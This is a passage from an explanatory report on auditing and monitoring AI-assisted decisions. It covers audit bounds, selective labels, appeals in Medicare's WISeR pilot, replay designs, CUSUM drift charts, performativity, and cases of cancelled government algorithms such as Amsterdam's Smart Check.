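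Serious errors may be so rare that an audit finds none. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then about 3/n, where n is the number of cases audited, as it was earlier for rare harms in trials. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n. After 300 audited cases with no serious errors, the rate could still be 1%. The office would need 3,000 such cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If it found one serious error, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n.

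### When only some outcomes are known

Audits work when an expert can establish the truth from the file. When only later events can establish it, the selective labels problem returns. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a lender, who must make a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes how child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they chose to investigate.

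Suppose the invented office learned the truth only about the cases it flagged. It would know about its 88 correct flags and 72 false alarms, but not about its 12 misses. Its loss would appear to be 72 instead of 192. If misses then rose to 22, the only change in its records would be ten fewer correct flags, which could equally mean that fewer people needed help that year.

A common statistical correction gives extra weight to known outcomes in cases that resemble those with unknown outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here, even if the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if staff always clear a certain kind of case, there are no known outcomes of that kind to weight. The problem is worse if the decision-maker also saw something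 that nobody recorded, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes about judges. Two defendants with identical files, for instance, may have behaved differently in court.

The most direct remedy is random double review, in which a second person examines a random sample of cases whatever the first decision was. This would find some of the office's misses, but it takes a lot of work. Reviewing 200 of the unflagged files would turn up about 3 misses at the present rate and about 5 at the rate that triggers withdrawal, a difference too small to act on. A second review also can't show what would have happened if the decision had been different. To learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay, a lender has to approve some of them at random and accept the losses, and a court could hardly grant bail that way.

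Organisations can sometimes learn from existing differences between their staff. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one officer might approve an applicant whom another refuses. If applicants are assigned to officers at random, the extra people a lenient officer approves show how some of a strict officer's refusals would have turned out. The outcomes for applicants whom every officer would refuse remain unknown.

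### What appeals in Medicare's WISeR pilot can show

Appeals provide an independent check on only some decisions, because the people affected choose which ones to appeal. A pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, shows how much appeals can miss. Since January 2026, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), private companies in six states have used AI to review doctors' requests to provide certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review every denial.

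A doctor whose request is denied can resubmit it any number of times, but a resubmission is not an appeal. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) both explain that appeal rights become available if the doctor provides the treatment anyway, submits a claim and has it denied. So before anyone can appeal, the doctor has to treat the patient knowing that Medicare may not pay. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes an 83-year-old man in Seattle whose doctors requested approval for an injection three times and were denied each time. If he never has the injection, his case can't affect the reversal rate. Wrongly approved treatments can't affect it either, because nobody appeals an approval.

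Doctors may also stop requesting approval for some treatments. A study by Neprash and Barnett, summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), found that use of steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20% in the pilot's first six months, compared with other states. CMS chose these services because many of the treatments may be unnecessary, but the appeal records can't be used to tell which of the treatments patients didn't get were needed.

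Figures from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, show how far the success rate of appeals could be from the error rate of all denials. The health policy organisation KFF found that 80.7% of appeals in 2024 fully or partly overturned the denial, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. But patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of denials, according to ACOI's *KFF Prior Auth Analysis Shows Low Rates of Appeal Following Denial* (2026), so appeals overturned about 9% of all denials. Assuming every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

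Reversal rates are also an unreliable way to compare programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports reversal rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47% for privately managed Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The lower Medicaid rate may mean that its insurers make better decisions, or that its patients are less able to pursue a strong case.

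WISeR's payment rules in effect treat an unchallenged denial as correct. A contractor can earn 25% of the typical cost of a denied treatment, subject to adjustments, unless a resubmission or an appeal reverses the denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this discourages wrongful denials because contractors lose the payment after a reversal and bear the cost of reviewing resubmissions. That deterrent works only if somebody challenges the denial. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments to inaccurate contractors, but by only 5–10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

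Those records also show why a log must include the system's settings. Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the Ohio contractor planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Approvals from such a period can't be used to measure anyone's judgment. The denial rate could also rise from July 2026 even if the contractors' accuracy stayed the same. Contractors were due to start exempting doctors who had at least 90% of their requests approved, which removes many of the easiest requests.

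Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS questioned one contractor about its "denial patterns", but that the agency's letters don't establish whether patients lost care they needed. Congress could soon cut off the pilot's funding, because the spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026. A random audit of both approvals and denials, with some way to find patients whose doctors never applied, would be much better evidence for that decision than a reversal rate.

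### Test cases with known answers

An organisation can also seed the workflow with cases whose right answers it already knows. Some of these cases carry a wrong AI recommendation, and the share of those errors that staff correct is an estimate of s. With 50 seeded errors, the office could estimate its s of 40% to within about 14 percentage points. A random audit would have to cover more than 800 cases to find 50 natural AI errors. The office also needs seeded cases with right recommendations, or it would reward staff who reject every recommendation.

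*Human review* suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. The ICO offers this as a way to make sure the reviewer's input is meaningful. An office could use one to find out whether staff maintain a valid objection under pressure. In the heart-sound experiment, some participants gave up correct first answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, and an ordinary log would record that as agreement.

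Seeded errors, like those inserted in laboratory experiments, may be easier to catch than the AI's natural mistakes, so the best source is old cases in which an audit found a real AI error. Staff who recognise the test cases will take more care with them, and frequent tests may make staff more watchful in general, so s may be lower when the testing stops. The office also has to remove every seeded case before it leads to a letter, a payment or a treatment.

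### Replaying cases with one partner missing

None of these methods provides the unassisted baseline, which requires someone to decide real cases again without the AI. Khosravi and Huo (2026) call this a human-only replay in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*. An agent-only replay runs the AI without the person. Their TEAM-DESIGN method, published in September 2026, determines which cases to replay when there is money for only some of them.

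It starts with a small pilot in which the person, the AI and the pair all do the same tasks. The pilot shows roughly how far the pair is ahead of each baseline, and which kinds of task have results that are hard to predict. Every later task then gets two probabilities, one for each kind of replay. Between the limits that the method sets, the probability q for a given baseline is proportional to

√(v / c) / d

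where v is the expected squared error in predicting the baseline's result on that task, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the gap between the pair's estimated advantage and the advantage required. If a replay costs four times as much, the method buys it half as often. Since the pair has to beat both baselines to pass, the method also shifts money towards whichever comparison is harder to settle.

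The tasks to replay are then chosen at random. Suppose the pair got a case right, and the pilot suggests that staff alone would be right in 80% of such cases. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the probability of a replay, q, is 0.2, one such case in five is replayed, so the correction from each replay is multiplied by five. If the staff are wrong in the replay, the estimate is 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.2, and if they are right, it is 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.8. Averaged over the chance of a replay, the estimates are exactly 1 and 0, the true gains. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

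In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN correctly showed 77.1% of the time that the pair beat both baselines. A standard method based only on uncertainty and cost did so 65.1% of the time on the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the standard method did better, at 44.4% compared with 39.1% for TEAM-DESIGN.

Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and skin lesions in six study settings. In all six, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. In two settings, the gain over clinicians alone could be due to chance. If a pair must beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, none of the six pairings would be worth keeping, but that rule makes sense only if a hospital is free to let the AI decide alone.

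If the fallback is staff without AI, the office can spend its whole budget on human-only replays, because the AI's outputs are already in the log and the AI-only baseline needs no replays. Suppose that in 10% of cases only one of the two, the pair or the staff alone, is right. The office would then need about 560 replays to get a margin of error as small as the 2.6-point gain it hopes to confirm. The person replaying a case must not have seen the AI's answer to it, and someone still has to establish the correct answer. Replays also keep the unassisted baseline up to date.

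### How well reviewers do on the cases they receive

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a method for testing triage systems before deployment, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). If the AI keeps a share c of cases and is right in a share a of those, and reviewers get a share h′ of the remainder right, then joint accuracy is

J = c·a + (1 − c)·h′

Many organisations assume that a case is safe once a person has it, which sets h′ to 100%. READY treats h′ as a quantity to measure or, failing that, as an assumption to state openly. It also calculates the lowest value of h′ at which the system would still meet its target.

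Suppose the invented office let its AI decide 800 cases, with 97% accuracy, and sent the other 200 to staff. To reach 95% overall, the staff would have to get at least 87% of their 200 right. Their unassisted baseline of 89% is above that, but it is for the full caseload, and the AI passed on the harder cases. If staff got only 80% of those right, joint accuracy would be 93.6%, slightly lower than the AI's alone.

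The office might measure h′ and find that staff got 178 of the 200 cases right, which is 89%. READY would still not approve the system, because it requires the lower confidence bound to meet the target, and with 200 cases that bound is about 85%. This requirement guards against approving a system because of a lucky sample.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems that audited patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% under the same type of review rule, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The rule selected cases for review based on each system's stated confidence, so the difference in workload could not be predicted from accuracy alone. The comparison rests on assumptions about how well reviewers would do, which a hospital would have to replace with its own measurements.

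### Error rates by group

An acceptable average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 cases come from people who applied in a second language, and 10 of these cases are positive. If 4 of the office's 12 misses fall among those 10, overall sensitivity is 88%, but it is 60% for this group and 91% for everyone else.

A random audit would probably include too few positive cases from the smaller group to estimate its sensitivity precisely. Among 1,314 cases there would be about 13, giving a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. The office can instead sample extra cases from the group and give them less weight when it calculates overall accuracy. It should compare the group's result with how staff do for the same group without AI. If the AI makes decisions worse only for that group, the office may be able to restrict its use to other cases.

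Complaints and appeals are especially unreliable for comparing groups. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. A group with few successful appeals may be receiving good decisions, or may have given up challenging bad ones.

Audits can reproduce the same unfairness. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies a way to address selective labels by using experts' consistent judgments in place of missing outcomes. It tests this under different assumptions about biases that the experts share, and reports specificity for women separately. In an audit that relies on expert judgment, auditors who share the staff's mistaken beliefs about a group will mark the resulting errors as correct decisions, and a larger sample won't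 correct this.

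## Detecting a decline over time

An audit measures joint accuracy over one period, but cases, software and working habits keep changing afterwards. Drift is any such change that alters a system's accuracy after deployment. An office can't count on its staff to notice drift. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment never noticed that their AI was failing, and Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that human reviewers are no safeguard against errors they cannot see.

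### Four causes of decline

Suppose the invented office's error rate rises from 8.4% to 12.5%, above the 11.0% its staff managed without AI. By the formula for joint accuracy, this could happen if the AI's own accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.5% while the staff treated its answers as before. It could also happen if the AI stayed the same but the staff changed 89 of its right answers to wrong ones, instead of 48. Replacing the AI would fix only the first problem, so the office needs to know the cause of the decline as well as its size.

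| Cause | Measurement that reveals it | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases | Mix of incoming cases, with recent audits split by type | The AI does as well as before on old cases but worse on new ones |
| Changed model or data feed | The same old cases, sent through the live system again | The AI's answers to identical cases change |
| People check less | Seeded AI errors | Staff correct fewer of them but do as well as ever without the AI |
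| People lose skill | Cases that the same people decide without the AI | Their unassisted accuracy falls |

Cases can change while the software stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems among the reasons that an unmodified model may behave differently. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it. An office can track the mix of incoming cases without knowing any correct answers, which makes this the quickest of the four measurements. But a new mix doesn't always reduce accuracy, so the office still needs audits to check whether accuracy has fallen.

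Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, recommends testing each new version of a model on a fixed set of cases and checking that incoming data are complete and in the right format. Both checks are needed because running old cases directly through the model won't reveal a fault in the data feed, such as a field on the application form that now arrives blank. Sending the old cases through the whole live system tests the data feed as well.

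The error count may not show that people are checking less. If the office's staff accepted every answer without looking, accuracy would rise from 91.6% to 94.0%, because they would no longer spoil 48 right answers. The loss would barely change, from 192 to 195. But the office would no longer be protected if the AI got worse. Each point of accuracy the AI lost would lower the office's accuracy by a full point, instead of about 0.55. Seeded errors would reveal the lack of checking before the AI failed.

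Staff skill takes the longest to measure. For AI systems that write up medical consultations, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write a brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before they see the AI's. If the office's staff decided 1 in 20 of their 1,000 cases without the AI, the estimate of their accuracy would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A gradual loss of skill could go undetected for years in samples that small. Staff turnover can also lower average unassisted accuracy even if nobody has lost skill, so the office should track each person's accuracy as well as the average.

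*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that contracts specify which monitoring the supplier does and which the user does. A supplier can test its model on a fixed set of cases, but it usually can't tell whether a customer's staff are checking less or losing skill.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A monthly error count is a poor alarm because it varies so much by chance. If the office audited 100 cases a month and its error rate stayed at 8.4%, it would still find 13 or more errors in about one month out of thirteen. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence from case to case.

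The office first chooses the error rate it wants to detect, here 12.5%. The chart then works as follows.

1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each audited error, add ln(0.125 / 0.084), which is about 0.397.
3. For each correct decision, add ln(0.875 / 0.916), which is about −0.046.
4. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 4.

The amounts reflect how strongly each result points to the higher error rate. An error is about 1.49 times as likely at 12.5% as at 8.4%, and 0.397 is the logarithm of that ratio. A correct decision is only slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts little from the score. If the first audited case is an error, the score rises to 0.397. Four correct decisions reduce it to 0.214, and a second error raises it to 0.612.

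The floor at zero keeps a long run of good results from offsetting later errors. Without it, the score might be far below zero when a decline began, and the first errors would only bring it back to where it started.

After a rise to 12.5%, the score grows by an average of 0.125 × 0.397 − 0.875 × 0.046 per audited case, or about 0.00962 with unrounded inputs. At that rate, it takes roughly 416 cases to grow by 4, or about four months at 100 audits a month. If the office's 1,000 cases are a full year's work, it has only about 83 a month, and reaching 416 would take five months even if it audited every case.

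That calculation leaves out the floor. With the floor included, the average wait is about 330 cases. The larger figure is still safer for planning, because an unlucky office could wait twice as long.

### Speed against false alarms

A lower alarm level catches a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the office, with the wait calculated by the simple division.

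| Alarm level | Audited cases needed to detect a rise to 12.5% | Audited cases between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 312 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 416 | 6,700 |
| 5 | 520 | 19,000 |

At 100 audits a month, raising the level from 3 to 4 delays detection by about a month but lengthens the average time between false alarms from under two years to five and a half. The better level depends on what the office does after an alarm. If it only checks more files, a false alarm does little harm. If it suspends the system, a false alarm puts staff back on the fallback, with a loss of 290 instead of 192. The office could also use two levels, adding audits at 3 and suspending the system at 5.

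Some dips in performance recover by themselves. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model that averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, with scores between 0.66 and 0.74 in different parts of that period. A hospital that reacted to every low stretch would have investigated a model that showed no lasting decline.

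What the chart counts matters more than where its alarm level is set. The office's withdrawal rule applies at 22 misses and 72 false alarms per 1,000 cases, an overall error rate of 9.4%. The chart's score tends to rise only if the error rate is above about 10.3%, because it takes nearly nine correct decisions to cancel one error. The system could therefore reach the office's withdrawal threshold without triggering the chart's alarm.

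A separate chart for misses would match the rule better. A chart set to detect a rise from 12 to 22 misses per 1,000 adds about 0.606 for each miss and subtracts about 0.010 for every other audited case. With an alarm level of 4, the same division gives about 1,180 cases before an alarm, or a year at 100 a month. By then the audited cases alone would include about 12 more misses than at the old rate. For an error this rare and serious, the office also needs faster warning signs, such as a sudden change in the data or in how often staff disagree with the AI.

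### When a useful warning spoils its own score

The chart depends on knowing whether each decision was right. If the office judges decisions by what happened later, a successful system can look like a failing one. Suppose a hospital's AI warns that 100 patients are at high risk, and 60 of them would come to harm without treatment. Treatment prevents three quarters of the harm. If doctors treat 20 of the 100, without regard to which are in real danger, 51 patients come to harm. Once doctors trust the AI and treat 80, 24 do. The share of warnings that seem correct falls from 51% to 24%, even though the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

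Researchers call this performativity, meaning that the prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The change can instead make the prediction look accurate. For example, a hospital may be more willing to readmit patients whom a model has labelled high-risk, and those readmissions then seem to confirm the label. The doctors' treatment choices did the same for the false labels in the invented-disease experiment.

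Auditors can avoid much of this problem by judging each decision from the file as it stood at the time, but the file may not be enough to tell whether a prediction was correct, such as a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis.

### Using only the patients nobody treated

If doctors follow the AI's warnings, the patients who receive only standard care are mostly those it rated low-risk. Scoring the AI on these patients alone avoids outcomes altered by extra treatment, but the resulting error rate provides little evidence of its accuracy on high-risk patients. The rate can also change simply because doctors begin to trust the AI more.

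In this setting, the usual correction for selective labels gives extra weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. But it needs accurate treatment probabilities, and if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk, the few left untreated get enormous weights.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, avoid the weights by using a narrower check. They test, for example, whether about 30% of the untreated patients to whom the AI gave a 30% risk still come to harm. If doctors start treating more of these patients, fewer remain to check, but the share expected to come to harm need not change. They prove that a monitor can rely on untreated patients alone if either of two assumptions holds.

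The first assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. This holds if doctors decide by the prediction alone. It fails if a doctor also treats a patient for looking frail, unless the records include frailty and the monitor takes it into account. The second assumption allows for such unrecorded reasons, provided that they distort the result at each risk level by the same amount in every period. The distortion then cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

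Their chart is a version of the CUSUM for predicted risks. It keeps re-estimating the AI's normal performance from past patients and recalculates the alarm level as data arrive, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays near a chosen limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, it generally detected a decline more often than the alternatives. The weighting method never detected it when doctors trusted the AI highly, even though it was given the true treatment probabilities. Greater trust generally slowed detection with the new chart too, because the decline was largest among high-risk patients and doctors left few of them untreated.

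Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and began simulated monitoring in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not separate these causes, and the researchers simply assumed that the first of the two conditions held.

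When they kept retraining the model instead, and monitored it from October 2020, the chart showed no decline. The model had a 54% chance, rising to 59%, of ranking a patient who became sick above one who didn't. Guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore pass this kind of monitoring while being barely useful, because its predicted risks can match the observed rates without separating the patients who become sick from those who don't. To decide whether the model was worth keeping, a hospital would also need to measure how well it ranks patients.

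### Six ways to monitor the same model

The right chart also depends on what counts as a failure and whether the hospital can randomise treatment. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) explored this with a simulated model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician decides whether to book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge.

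The study compared three criteria for the model: giving correct predictions often enough on average, doing so in each of several named groups, and avoiding overconfident predictions in any of those groups. Each criterion can be checked with ordinary records or with data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up, which makes six procedures. Two assumptions matter here. "Overlap" means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option. "Recorded reasons" means that the records contain everything that links the clinician's choice to the patient's outcome.

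| What the chart checks | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct often enough on average | Overlap and recorded reasons | Overlap |
| Correct often enough in each named group | Overlap and recorded reasons | Overlap |
| Not overconfident in any named group | Recorded reasons | None |

With ordinary records, the first two criteria also require a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatment after the model goes live. No amount of ordinary data can confirm that the assumptions hold. Random assignment would ensure overlap and remove the need to record clinicians' reasons for choosing a treatment, but a hospital could more easily randomise a follow-up appointment than antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

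The simulations covered twelve situations, each with a sudden change after 500 patients. The change affected outcomes with or without follow-up, reached everyone or only some patients, and raised the risk by 10% or 20%. A simple chart that ignored performativity detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, but only because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began acting on its predictions. In other situations, the chart was among the slowest.

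The chart that checked for overconfidence detected the decline most reliably of those that corrected for performativity. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. It did about as well with ordinary records as with random assignment, and Feng and colleagues consider the version that uses ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm may mean that the model has got worse or that it was always overconfident about some small group.

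For the other charts, random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without it. This was because more patients went home without an appointment when clinicians made the decision.

All six procedures measure the AI's predictions, so to measure joint accuracy, a hospital still needs audits or outcomes for the human-AI pair.

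### Agreement between models when nobody knows the answer

Even untreated patients' outcomes may take weeks to appear. A faster approach is to compare the AI with other models as each case comes in. Fang, Johnston and colleagues built such a monitor at Stanford for software that detects bleeding in the brain, and tested it on 2,919 examinations (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025).

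The monitor consists of five other models with different designs, each trained to find the same kind of bleed. For every scan, it reports how many of the five agree with the main AI. Based on that number, the radiologist can have more, the same or less confidence in the AI's answer, and may look again or ask for a second opinion. The monitor needs only the scan and the main AI's answer, so a hospital can use it with commercial software whose inner workings are secret.

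*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the study, reports that when the AI reported a bleed, alerts about low agreement improved accuracy enough to outweigh the false alerts, regardless of how common bleeds were. When the AI reported no bleed, alerts gave modest gains if bleeds were common, but the false alerts often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

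For example, the AI in the invented office flags 130 cases, 45 of them wrongly, and clears 870, 15 of them wrongly. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on two thirds of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It would give 30 useful alerts and about 9 false ones among the flagged cases, and 10 useful alerts and about 86 false ones among the cleared cases. The office might still accept nearly nine false alerts for each useful one, since it weights a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm. But staff who see that many false alerts may start to ignore them.

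Checking whether models agree does not catch an error that they all share. In the Stanford study, the monitor's mistakes typically came on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds or with features that look much like a bleed. If all five models miss the same bleed as the main AI, the monitor shows full agreement, and the radiologist is falsely reassured about the scan that most needs a second look. The traffic light in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial has the same weakness.

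Fang and colleagues found that four or five models worked best, and that the benefit of more training data began to level off at about a quarter of the full set. The monitor's performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race, so a hospital would have to check it for each group, as it would the AI.

A hospital could also plot average agreement each month to look for drift. A faulty update to the main AI should lower agreement, because the other five models haven't changed. A new scanner that degrades every image might mislead all six in the same way and leave agreement high. The study measured confidence in individual results and did not test how quickly a fall in agreement would reveal a decline. Of these checks, only a random audit, even a small one, can find errors the models share.

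### How much monitoring organisations do

In the United States, 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, according to a national survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most of those hospitals did not continuously detect drift. An earlier survey, described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), found that about a quarter of hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside* asserts that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no count. That could be true even if most hospitals do some monitoring, because a hospital may check only a few of its tools.

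*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Yesil doesn't name the review, and the figure covers only what the studies reported, which may differ from what the hospitals did. A study written around launch may leave out arrangements for the following years. Even if every report were complete and the 12 deployments were a random sample, zero out of 12 would be compatible with formal oversight in up to 22% of deployments. The claim also doesn't contradict the survey, because it concerns formal oversight by clinicians, while a hospital in the survey could count as monitoring if its technical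 staff tracked the software.

Some hospitals now have better tools for detecting a decline. The platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) records the inputs, output, model version and clinician's interaction for every result. It runs each new model silently before doctors see its answers, and it sends a short questionnaire about the reason to any doctor who gives an output a bad rating. These records would help a hospital detect a change in its cases or in the model. To find out whether its doctors were losing skill, the hospital would still have to ask them to read some scans without the AI.

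*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers now need to produce evidence on how to monitor AI, as well as make the case for monitoring it. It calls for studies of how to audit AI when few correct answers are available and how to measure over-reliance and loss of skill. According to the review, it is also unsettled which measurements should lead a hospital to act.

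## Case reports of systems stopped, changed or kept

Organisations have been withdrawing AI systems even though researchers have not settled which measurements should lead them to do so. Reports of these decisions show who made them and what reasons they gave. Two research teams have collected such reports, and a few cases are documented well enough to show what part people played and whether anyone measured how well they and the AI performed together.

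### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled by September 2020. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news stories and official documents. They wrote a short account of why each system was stopped, then counted the factors in those accounts. They also prepared longer case studies of 12 of the systems and interviewed 23 people in all.

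| Factor in the decision | Systems, of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

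The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, but the table doesn't show which factor was decisive. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to establish from desk research, especially for media coverage. The effect of a court order to stop using a system is clear, but a newspaper story that precedes a cancellation may or may not have caused it.

The category closest to measured inaccuracy is concern about effectiveness, meaning doubt inside government about whether the system did what it was designed to do. An audit with a known error rate would count here, but so would a police chief's impression that a crime-prediction tool wasn't helping. Far fewer than 31 systems may therefore have ended because somebody measured their errors.

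Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, so there was probably nothing to measure. Some of the police forces may have already tried the technology, however. These bans also inflate the figure for legal action, because nine of its 19 cases were city councils passing bans. Only the other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded.

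Public bodies had put 31 of the systems into use before stopping them. Critical media coverage featured in 17 of these cases, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. Known errors alone were often not enough to stop a system. For two years Michigan used a system that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, and for nearly four years Australia used one that issued incorrect welfare debts. Redden and colleagues found that both systems stayed in use after reviews, press reports and legal challenges had made the harm clear.

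The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an outside review of its predictive policing system during a trial, and used the findings in deciding not to continue. Organisations are more likely to act on a measurement if they arrange it before they depend on the system.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to have an algorithm abandoned. The researchers define abandonment as ending an algorithm's development or use because of actual or potential harm. They found cases through incident databases, experts and web searches, and built a timeline for each from public documents. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms. The researchers picked cases for their variety and for the amount of information available, so this 60% share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed in general.

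A typical campaign began when outsiders discovered that the algorithm existed or was doing harm. They gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who decided whether to repair or abandon the system. Owners themselves chose to end most of the abandoned algorithms. Relatively few explained why, but those who did often mentioned harm. Johnson and colleagues did not count the reasons, and they suspect that some owners had other reasons, such as cost or pressure from shareholders.

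Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. After an algorithm cut people's care budgets in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. By contrast, the US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot two days after an activist's screenshots of its harmful advice went viral. The difference in speed reflects publicity more than the relative accuracy of the two systems.

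Outside audits were highly effective when critics could carry them out. An audit usually involves feeding cases to the algorithm and examining its outputs, but Johnson and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do this when a social worker operates the system inside an agency. This makes hybrid systems among the hardest to test from outside. Even with the software, critics could measure only the AI-alone baseline. They would need the agency's records to learn what its staff did with the scores.

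Neither collection can therefore be used to estimate how often measured inaccuracy led organisations to stop using a system. Individual cases give a better idea of what organisations measured and how much those measurements mattered.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had made this first selection themselves, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. An investigator can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, so a false alarm burdens the applicant. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

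According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A second officer investigated it, and a third employee decided whether to pay the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained them to use the model's output and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias.

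Amsterdam's welfare fraud model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city first tried it on old applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed results supplied by the city and reported that people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged.

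Whether this counts as bias depends on the measure. One set of test results for the first model shows the difficulty.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
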